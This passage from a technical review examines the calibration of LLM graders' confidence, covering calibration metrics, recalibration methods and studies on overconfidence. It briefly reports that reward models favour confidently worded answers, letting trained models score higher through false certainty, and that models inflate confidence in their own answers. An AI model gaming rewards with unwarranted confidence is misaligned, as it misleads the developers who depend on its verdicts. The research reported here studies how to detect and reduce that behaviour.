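| Linear probe | The model's internal activations, and labelled verdicts for training | 1 |

The linear probe in the last row is Radharapu and colleagues' own method. It is a simple regression that predicts whether a verdict is right from the model's internal activations, so it works only on models whose weights the developer can run.

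### Expected calibration error

Suppose a grader has returned 100 verdicts. It gave 80 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 64 of those are right. It gave the other 20 a confidence of 0.60, and 12 of those are right. In total, 76 verdicts are right and 24 are wrong. The grader is overconfident on the first group, where its accuracy is 80%, and perfectly calibrated on the second, where its accuracy is 60%.

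Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most familiar summary of such gaps. The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to the number of verdicts:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. The example gives 0.8 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12.

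Because the formula takes absolute values, an ECE of 0.12 could also describe an underconfident grader. To show the direction of the error, ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.88 − 0.76 = +0.12 here. A more serious weakness is that the grader's ECE would be zero if it reported 76% confidence on all 100 verdicts, even though this would not help anyone tell the correct verdicts from the wrong ones.

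The choice of bins can also hide errors. Suppose a different grader gives 50 verdicts at 0.92, all of them right, and 50 at 0.98, of which 45 are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 verdicts fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty, the two groups fall in separate bins, each off by 8 points, so the ECE is 0.08. Some researchers use bins that hold equal numbers of verdicts, but they still have to choose how many bins to use.

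Small samples usually push ECE up. If a perfectly calibrated grader reports 80% confidence on ten verdicts, usually it won't get exactly eight right, and the expected gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.10. With a thousand verdicts, the expected gap is about 0.01. A test of 350 items divided into ten bins has 35 verdicts per bin on average, and often far fewer in the low-confidence bins. Afrin and Shihab, who had 24 test items per task, used four bins and drew conclusions only from results pooled over many tests.

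Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. The researcher sorts the verdicts by confidence, subtracts each verdict's confidence from its outcome, divides the difference by N, and keeps a running total. The statistic is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points, including its starting value of zero. In the example, with tied verdicts added together, the total is 0 after the 20 less confident verdicts and −0.12 after all 100, so the statistic is 0.12. Radharapu and colleagues weight each step by its confidence, so errors at high confidence count more. Like ECE, the statistic would be zero for the grader that reported 76% every time.

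### Brier score, log loss and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence, c_i, and its outcome, y_i, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

In the example, each right verdict at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.9025. At 0.60, a right verdict adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 19.4, which gives a score of 0.194, and a lower score is better.

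The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If a verdict has probability p of being right and the grader reports c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The grader controls only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. The rule would not be proper without the squares. If the penalty were |c − y| and p were 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 would receive an average penalty of 0.48 and a report of 1 would receive only 0.40, so the grader would score better by claiming false certainty, much as binary scoring rewards guessing.

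A Brier score measures more than calibration. In the example, 0.018 of the 0.194 comes from miscalibration. The other 0.176 would remain if the grader reported 80% and 60% for its two groups, because each group would still contain both right and wrong verdicts. The score also depends on how hard the task is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate that a model that guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% each time scores 0.1875. That is slightly better than the example grader, which is right three times as often.

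Log loss is also proper:

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y_i × ln c_i + (1 − y_i) × ln(1 − c_i)]

Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong verdict adds 3.0 to the sum at 95% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, whereas the Brier penalty rises only from 0.90 to almost 1. At 100% the log loss is infinite, so researchers cap the confidence just below 1. Afrin and Shihab, and Li and colleagues, both set the cap one-millionth below 1, which makes the penalty 13.8. If a grader often reports 100%, which repeated sampling makes more likely, its log loss can depend largely on where the researcher set the cap.

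### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 1 means that every right verdict ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 76 × 24 = 1,824 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict. The right verdict has higher confidence in 64 × 8 = 512 of them, and 1,120 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (512 + 560)/1,824, or about 0.59.

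AUROC depends only on the order of the grader's confidences, so halving every one would not change it. It also doesn't measure the error rate, so a grader with an AUROC of 0.9 could be wrong on 2% of items or on 60%.

The risk-coverage curve shows what abstention would achieve. For each possible threshold τ,

coverage(τ) = verdicts with c_i ≥ τ, divided by N

risk(τ) = wrong verdicts with c_i ≥ τ, divided by all verdicts with c_i ≥ τ

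Risk is the selective error rate. The example grader gives only two points on the curve. It can return all 100 verdicts, with an error rate of 24%, or abstain on the 20 verdicts with a confidence of 0.60. Abstaining removes eight wrong verdicts and twelve right ones, which leaves 16 errors in 80, or 20%. With a perfect ranking, 20 abstentions would have removed 20 errors and left 4 in 80, or 5%.

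Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. The area depends on overall accuracy as well as ranking, so a more accurate grader can have a better AURC even if its confidence is useless. It also averages over levels of coverage that a developer may never use. Different summaries of ranking can give conflicting results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared confidence sources for GPT-4.1-mini on hard science questions. Agreement across samples correlated most strongly with being right, but stated confidence had a better AURC, 0.30 against 0.44. With only 50 questions, neither difference is reliable.

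Tian and colleagues propose the TH-Score, which uses only verdicts with very high or very low confidence, by default within 10 points of either end of the scale. The score is (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) multiplied by the percentage of verdicts in those ranges, or about 28 for the example. Their published scores are half what this formula gives for the accuracies and percentages reported with them, so anyone comparing a new grader's score with theirs should halve the new score first.

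### Good calibration with poor ranking, and the reverse

The table compares four graders that are each right on 76 of 100 items. ECE is calculated with ten equal bins. The last column gives each grader's error rate after it abstains on its 20 least confident verdicts, or on 20 random ones if all its verdicts have the same confidence.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Error rate at 80% coverage |
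|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 80 items, 0.60 on 20 (the example) | 0.12 | 0.194 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 0.80 and 0.60 on the same items | 0 | 0.176 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 0.76 on every item | 0 | 0.182 | 0.50 | 24% |
| 0.99 when right, 0.97 when wrong | 0.23 | 0.226 | 1.00 | 5% |

The last grader has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it is by far the best for abstention because a threshold of 0.98 would remove all its errors. The grader that reports 0.76 every time has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the example, but its abstentions are random.

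AUROC and ECE can move in opposite directions in real measurements too. When Li and colleagues gave JEV four answers to choose from and averaged its probabilities over four orderings, AUROC improved from 0.815 to 0.854 while ECE worsened from 0.046 to 0.106. The test had only 100 questions, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

Calibration still matters when the threshold comes from a formula. If a wrong verdict loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, Chow's threshold is 0.9. The example grader would return its 80 verdicts at 0.95 confidence, of which 64 are right and 16 wrong, and score 64 − 144 = −80. Abstaining on everything would have scored 0. A developer with enough labelled items can avoid this by choosing the threshold from the observed error rates, and then only the ranking of the grader's confidences matters. All these measures assume that the reference labels are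 right, which is doubtful for some items.

### Recalibration

A developer can often correct miscalibration without retraining the grader, by passing each confidence through a fixed function. Temperature scaling uses one parameter, T, and Platt scaling uses two, a and b:

Temperature scaling: c′ = σ(logit(c)/T)

Platt scaling: c′ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) is ln(c/(1 − c)), and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. This T is unrelated to the setting that makes outputs vary. A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%. The developer usually picks the parameters that minimise log loss on a set of labelled verdicts.

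In the example, a T of about 2.1 lowers 0.95 to the correct 0.80, but it also lowers 0.60, which was already correct, to 0.55. Platt scaling with a at about 0.39 and b at about 0.25 gives both groups the correct confidence, as the second row of the table shows. ECE falls from 0.12 to 0, but AUROC and the selective error rate do not change. Afrin and Shihab prove that no strictly increasing correction can change these two measures, because it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence.

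Experiments have found that calibration can improve with little change in how well scores rank items. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) found that 14 of 17 recalibration methods significantly improved graders' scores, and concluded that the methods corrected the scale of the scores rather than the ranking of the items. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and found that a higher temperature lowered one model's ECE and Brier score but left its AUROC almost unchanged.

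There are exceptions. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, can give different confidences the same value and so create ties. With three or more options, such as A, B and "tie", temperature scaling of the logits can change the order of two items. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which two items have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512, which become 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. Whether two items swap places depends on the logits of the options the model did not choose. According to the paper, very few items meet the condition for swapping, so temperature scaling will seldom fix a poor ranking.

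A correction that works on one task may fail on another because the relation between confidence and accuracy can change. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for JEV on each of three tasks, using as few as 32 labelled pairs. On new items, log loss improved from 0.496 to 0.304 on one task but got slightly worse on the other two.

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a grader that gives every new item the same score. The scores would be identical whether 25% or 75% of the candidate answers were correct, so any probability the developer assigns must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

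They also measured how often corrections make the Brier score worse, using eight small open models as graders on eight tasks. Platt scaling fitted on one task worsened the score on another in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled items from the new task worsened it in 9%. The tests were small, but the result held when the researchers changed the model that had written the answers, with rates of 24% and 5%.

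Recalibrating a grader can also make an existing abstention rule perform worse. Afrin and Shihab had graders accept an answer when its score was at least 0.5 and abstain otherwise, with a penalty of 0.5 per abstention. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, which cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. A developer who recalibrates a grader should therefore retest the threshold on labelled items from the target task.

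## Measurements of graders' confidence

Graders are usually overconfident, but the size of the error depends heavily on what they are grading. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a calibration error of 39 percentage points in one study and 8 in another. Recent findings also conflict on whether stated confidence is better than token probabilities and whether newer models are better calibrated than older ones.

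### Fourteen graders on hard comparisons

JudgeBench is a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. In a study first posted in August 2025, Tian and colleagues had 14 models pick the better answer. The researchers collected stated confidence and agreement over ten samples from all 14 models, and token probabilities from eight. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of each confidence measure in percentage points. The accuracy column comes from the run with stated confidence.

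| Grader | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 66% | 27 | 18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 31 | 15 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 33 | 42 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 36 | 48 | 51 |
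| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30 | 14 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 | 67 | 66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

For eight of the 14 graders, accuracy and stated-confidence ECE add up to between 88 and 91. This would happen if the graders reported about 90% confidence on average, regardless of their accuracy. Much of the difference in ECE between Qwen3 and Llama-3.3-70B therefore reflects accuracy rather than how well stated confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

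Most graders that do not reason before replying had even higher errors with the other two sources. GPT-4.1's ECE rose from 26 points to about 35 with either, which implies an average confidence of about 98%. The two sources probably agree so closely because the prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so these graders choose before they have written any reasoning. If a grader gives its choice a probability of 98%, ten samples will nearly always match.

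A grader that reasons before giving its verdict can reason differently in each sample, and sampling worked better for several such graders. ECE fell from 12 to 7 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 31 to 15 for R1-Distill-Llama, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Part of the improvement came from higher accuracy, because the majority of ten verdicts was right more often than a single verdict. Sampling did not help Qwen3 or o3-mini, which also reason first.

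The bottom rows of the table are less reliable. Mistral-Nemo got 20% of the pairs right and GPT-4.1-nano 27%, where random guessing would get 50%, and Tian and colleagues do not explain why. Accuracy could fall this low if they counted unreadable replies as wrong, or accepted a verdict only when it stayed the same after the two answers were swapped. Either rule would exaggerate the graders' overconfidence.

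An overconfident grader's stated confidence can still help rank its verdicts by reliability. GPT-4.1 stated a confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale on 38% of the pairs, and 83% of those verdicts were right, compared with 63% overall. GPT-4o did so on 21% of the pairs and was right on 71% of them, compared with 50% overall. Keeping only these verdicts would have cut GPT-4.1's error rate from 37% to 17%, but left 62% of the pairs without a verdict. Mistral-Nemo stated similarly extreme confidence on 89% of the pairs and was right on only 20% of them, so its extreme confidence did not help identify correct verdicts.

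The TH-Score, which combines accuracy and coverage in these extreme ranges, was 7.6 for GPT-4.1 and −11.6 for Mistral-Nemo. The top two scores, 17.5 and 14.6, belong to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, but two of the paper's tables differ on which grader got which.

Tian and colleagues propose a remedy in which another model, the "fuser", reads the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several graders and returns its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3 as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and ECE fell from 12 to 6. A majority vote reached 80% accuracy and an ECE of 11, so the fuser's accuracy was about six points higher than that of voting.

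The result depended heavily on which model was the fuser. Qwen3 overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34. GPT-4o overruled it 118 times and was right in six, and its accuracy as a fuser was 50%, the same as when it graded alone. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best single graders, but its accuracy fell to 69% as a fuser. A developer would therefore need labelled items to choose a fuser, as well as the budget to run several graders on each item.

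### When token probabilities stop being informative

The probability a grader gives to the tokens of its verdict depends partly on the verdict's format. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, measured this probability for six general models and three models trained as graders. On 80 questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, the general models averaged 0.65 when they rated one answer from 0 to 9 and 0.80 when they compared two answers, with a tie allowed.

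Xie and colleagues suggest that a comparison gives the grader useful context. The number of options is another likely cause, since a grader may split its probability between 6 and 7 even when it gives almost none to low scores. GPT-4o's confidence averaged only 0.42 on the ratings, while that of the much older Llama-2-70B averaged 0.95. The researchers suspect that Llama-2-70B favoured the answers because a smaller Llama 2 model had written them. However, it rated no other family's answers in that test, so it may be just as confident about any answer.

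Asking graders to reason first raised these probabilities throughout, but high probabilities did not mean accurate verdicts. Xie and colleagues wrote 220 comparisons about the 2024 Olympics, with human labels. Every off-the-shelf grader except PandaLM had an average confidence between 0.96 and 0.99, but the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was only 0.68. PandaLM, a trained grader that gives its verdict before explaining it, had an average confidence of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.56. Llama-3-70B had a slightly lower F1, 0.54, with an average confidence of 0.98. Accuracy did rise with confidence among the six general models, so their probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking.

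Qi and colleagues found more extreme results in May 2026. Their graders checked whether a source supports a claim and replied in JSON. For GPT-4.1-mini, more than 99% of token probabilities were above 0.999. Probabilities this high can still rank answers correctly, but the ranking was no better than chance on two public datasets and backwards on the third.

The table gives AUROC, which measures ranking, for token probabilities and for the researchers' own method, VERDI, on two of these datasets. In SummEval, graders judge whether a news summary is consistent with its article, and in FEVER, they judge whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim.

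| Grader | SummEval, token probability | SummEval, VERDI | FEVER, token probability | FEVER, VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

Qwen3.5-27B's score of 0.325 means that when we pick one right and one wrong SummEval verdict at random, the wrong one has the higher probability about two thirds of the time. If a developer made the grader abstain below some threshold probability, it would tend to withhold its right verdicts and return its wrong ones.

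### Confidence from the reasoning

VERDI estimates confidence from the reasoning that the grader has already written, so it needs no further calls. The grader first lists the claims in the text, then checks each one against the source, and finally gives a verdict. In an example from Qi and colleagues, who work at the job-search company Indeed, a generated text makes three claims about a job applicant. The résumé supports the applicant's five years of Python and a cloud-computing certificate, but does not mention leading a team of 12. The grader therefore answers "no" when asked whether the claims are accurate. VERDI takes three signals from such reasoning:

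- **Step-verdict alignment** is the share of the grader's intermediate conclusions that support its final verdict. Here one of the three supports "no", so the value is 1/3. The paper prints 2/3, which does not fit its own definition.
- **Claim-level margin** is the share of claims on the majority side, here 2/3.
- **Evidence grounding** is the share of quoted passages that really appear in the source, weighted by length. It is low if the grader has invented its quotations.

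The example also shows a weakness of the first signal. The verdict "no" is correct, because one invented claim is enough to fail the text, but the verdict's alignment is low.

A logistic regression fitted on labelled verdicts combines these signals with counts of the words in the reasoning, hedging words such as "however", negations, and quotations. On SciFact, a third public dataset, of biomedical claims, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.51 for token probabilities. It also outperformed a method that samples five lines of reasoning, by 0.74 to 0.58 on FEVER but only 0.67 to 0.65 on a SummEval subset.

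The three signals account for only part of VERDI's performance. On Indeed's own data, the four counts alone reached 0.84, the three signals alone 0.72 and all seven features 0.83. The signals did slightly better than the counts on FEVER, but worse on SummEval. The comparison with token probabilities also favours VERDI, because only VERDI was trained on labelled verdicts. With the same labels, a developer could have noticed that Qwen3.5-27B's probabilities on SummEval tended to be higher for wrong verdicts and reversed their ranking, for an AUROC of 0.675 compared with VERDI's 0.637. VERDI would still have done better than the reversed probabilities for the two smaller Qwen models.

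On Indeed's data, how well the confidence measures worked depended heavily on the task. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities, which failed on the public datasets, had an AUROC of 0.91 when the grader checked whether a text attributed any claims to the applicant, and 0.84 when it checked whether the skills mentioned were relevant. VERDI scored 0.81 and 0.88 on the same two checks. Its best score was 0.92, on verifying job details, where token probabilities scored 0.71. Its score on exaggerated promises was 0.46, worse than chance.

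With GPT-5.4-mini, whose token probabilities are not available when it reasons, VERDI flagged 23% of the verdicts on job details for human review, including 88% of the wrong ones. Accuracy was 97% on the remaining verdicts, compared with 84% on all of them. The researchers used the cut-off that best separated right from wrong verdicts, so a cut-off set in advance may work less well. VERDI also cannot detect errors that follow consistently from a misreading. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least four fifths of the grader's steps agreed with its wrong verdict.

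### Stated confidence in newer models

Many commercial graders don't provide token probabilities, so stated confidence may be the only inexpensive option. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) argues that it has become the better option for leading proprietary models. Its main calibration test used ten such models and 2,700 items from AggreFact, in which the grader decides whether a source supports a claim.

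The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 and described what each range of numbers meant. A longer prompt added a warning that the grader had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and asked it to argue for both verdicts before choosing.

| Group of five models | Average calibration error, plain prompt | Average calibration error, longer prompt | Change in balanced accuracy |
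|---|---|---|---|
| Older (GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11.3 points | 6.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Newer (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 11.0 points | 7.9 points | +0.7 points |

The newer models were hardly better calibrated than the older ones with the plain prompt, and slightly worse with the longer prompt. The warning accounted for nearly all the improvement in calibration in both groups, while arguing both sides made almost no difference. Only the older models judged less accurately with the longer prompt. The paper calls the older models "pre-2025", although two of them, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in April and June 2025.

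The claim that stated confidence now beats token probabilities rests on a separate test in which four GPT models rated news summaries. The test compared stated confidence with G-Eval, which asks a model for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence's agreement with expert ratings held up better on the more subjective criteria than G-Eval's did. This weakens the general advice to prefer token probabilities, but the test did not measure calibration. Newer models still overstate their confidence, as older ones did, and a one-paragraph warning reduces the error but does not remove it.

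The overconfidence warning could also do harm, because graders receive it whether or not they are overconfident. Using ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found in July 2026 that some recent models are underconfident on certain questions. They tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. These models were answering questions, not grading, and a model that has to guess among four options can report a confidence of about 25%. A grader faced with an unfamiliar answer has no such obvious figure to report.

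Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, did worst, with a score of 0.367.

A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on 1 April 2026. The better models usually reported 25% confidence on these and were right more often than that. They could evidently recognise that they lacked the information, as a grader must when an item contains too little evidence.

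### The same models on different tasks

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, which helps separate the effects of task, generation and confidence source. The table gives calibration errors for stated confidence, in percentage points. The AggreFact figures are for the plain prompt.

| Model | JudgeBench (comparing two answers) | AggreFact (checking a claim against a source) | ConfidenceBench (answering questions) |
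|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 8.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 11.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.0 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 17.7 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 13.1 | 8.6 |

Model generation and confidence source can't explain the difference between GPT-4o's two results, because they were the same in both. The prompts and binning methods differed, but so did the difficulty. GPT-4o got 50% right on JudgeBench and had a balanced accuracy of 81% on AggreFact. If its stated confidence averaged about 89% on each, its calibration errors would be close to 39 and 8 points. The most likely explanation is that its confidence hardly falls when the items get harder.

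The same reasoning may explain why the evidence on newer models conflicts. From Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.6, calibration error fell on ConfidenceBench but rose slightly on AggreFact. Over the same releases, accuracy on ConfidenceBench rose from 58% to 69%, while balanced accuracy on AggreFact stayed between 81% and 82%. Newer models thus seem better calibrated mainly where they are also more accurate. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two benchmarks have so few models in common.

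Researchers disagree about which confidence source is better partly because they measured different things. On JudgeBench, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than token probabilities for six of the eight graders with both. But on Indeed's data, token probabilities ranked GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts better on three of the four criteria for which Qi and colleagues report both, for example by 0.84 to 0.61 on the relevance of skills. The better source therefore depends on whether the developer's abstention rule relies on calibration or only on ranking.

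### Recalibrating with labels from another task

Differences this large limit how far a developer can reuse a correction. Afrin and Shihab measured this in September 2026 on eight tasks of 40 items each, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and code. They tested thirteen graders, but the main results come from eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, which graded answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

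The graders' stated probabilities were very poor, with an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by reporting 50% every time. The table shows how two common corrections changed the score on new items, depending on where the labels came from.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
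| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the same task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the same task | −0.136 | 12% |

A correction from another task therefore often helps, especially if it has only one parameter. Platt scaling can also shift every confidence up or down to match the share of correct answers in the task that supplied the labels, which may be quite different from the share in the next task. Even the best correction in the table left an average Brier score of 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always giving 50%. Most of the benefit probably came from pulling extreme confidences towards the middle, which requires little knowledge of the new task.

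Stronger graders started with better-calibrated confidence, so they had less to gain from a correction fitted on another task. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average score of 0.299 (lower is better), and Platt scaling fitted on another task made it worse in 55% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task raised its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target task lowered it by the same amount and never made it worse. The comparison included only one leading model, so this pattern needs further testing.

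Afrin and Shihab also looked for a way to predict when a correction borrowed from another task would fail. The difference between the two tasks' shares of correct answers had a correlation of only 0.25 with the change in Brier score, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. They then built a statistical test that flags a correction only when its calibration error must exceed 10 points. The test detected 13% of the bad corrections with 1,024 labels from each task, and none with 16. However, 16 labels were enough to fit the temperature correction that did best in the table.

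## Training studies: where overconfidence comes from and what reduces it

Recalibration corrects a grader's confidence after training, but much of the overconfidence comes from training. Language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but post-training usually makes them overconfident. Researchers have reversed part of this effect by rewarding models for accurate confidence or for abstaining when they are likely to be wrong. Most of these experiments used models that answer questions, not graders.

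### What the model computes and what readers infer

A model's probabilities and its wording can convey very different degrees of certainty. The model may give its chosen answer a probability of 46% and then defend that answer without expressing any doubt. A developer who reads only a grader's written reasons has to infer its confidence from their tone.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. They had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o explain their answers to questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high. Readers then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates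 reached only about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Another 179 readers saw explanations that varied in wording and length. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave the answer and a level of certainty but no reasons. When the researchers counted only cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, both the calibration and the ranking of readers' estimates improved.

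These models are old, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) provides similar evidence with language models as the readers. It scored how well three models could verify the answers of Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Preference optimisation raised Tülu's accuracy by 3 to 16 points on four benchmarks, but the verification score changed by about 3 points or less. Developers should therefore take a grader's confidence from a number they can check against labels, not from how convincing its reasons sound.

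### How post-training makes models overconfident

Anthropic's 2022 paper on P(True) was among the early studies to find that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated, as the theory of pretraining predicts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six recent pretrained models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Post-training made calibration worse in all six. On average, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. Training accounted for 13 points of the increase in ECE, and the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's, accounted for the other 3.

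Errors that a model makes with very high confidence matter most for abstention, because no practical confidence threshold will catch them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% on 22,267 factual questions. Five pretrained models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and their post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. Sampling the answer ten times would not have exposed most of these errors, because the models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases.

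The size of this increase is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, one of the paper's tables shows a 35-fold rise in confident errors and another shows a tenfold rise. Removing the chat template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that most of the increase comes from training rather than the template. The template mattered much less in the MMLU experiment, which measured average calibration rather than extreme errors. Even without the template, post-trained models remained more overconfident than pretrained ones in both studies.

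Training on human preferences causes some of this overconfidence. In one common method, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models the same response with a high or a low confidence score attached. Every reward model they tested was biased towards high confidence, though to different degrees. A language model trained on such scores can score higher by stating high confidence, whether or not its answer is right. Reward models are a kind of grader, and their bias can spread to every model trained on their scores, including models later used as graders.

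Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. Its objective keeps improving as the gap between their probabilities widens, even if nothing the model has learned justifies the difference. Huang and colleagues followed a Llama-3.1-8B model through the stages of post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning concentrated its probability on fewer answers, and preference optimisation then widened the gap between the chosen answer and the alternatives.

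Limiting this gap during training reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. Five techniques applied after training, including cautious prompts and self-correction, removed at most about 8% of confident errors when they had to keep at least 97% of the right answers.

Reinforcement learning can leave some measures of a model's confidence useful even when others are poorly calibrated. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured confidence at different points in a model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, confidence was poorly calibrated before the reasoning began, but confidence over the completed reasoning was the best guide to which answers to keep. Developers of graders that reason before giving a verdict should therefore test confidence at the point where they will use it.

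### Confidence in a model's own answers

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own, and P(True) was 16 points higher.

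The researchers did this for all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Any general rise in confidence was therefore likely to worsen calibration. The effect may be smaller on answers a model would choose itself.

A grader usually receives the candidate answer in the user's message, which should avoid this bias. But the grader writes the verdict itself, so the bias may affect any confidence it states afterwards. A developer could ask for the confidence in a separate call that presents the verdict as the user's. This framing improved calibration for question-answering models, but it requires an extra call and needs testing on graders.

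### Abstention at each stage of training

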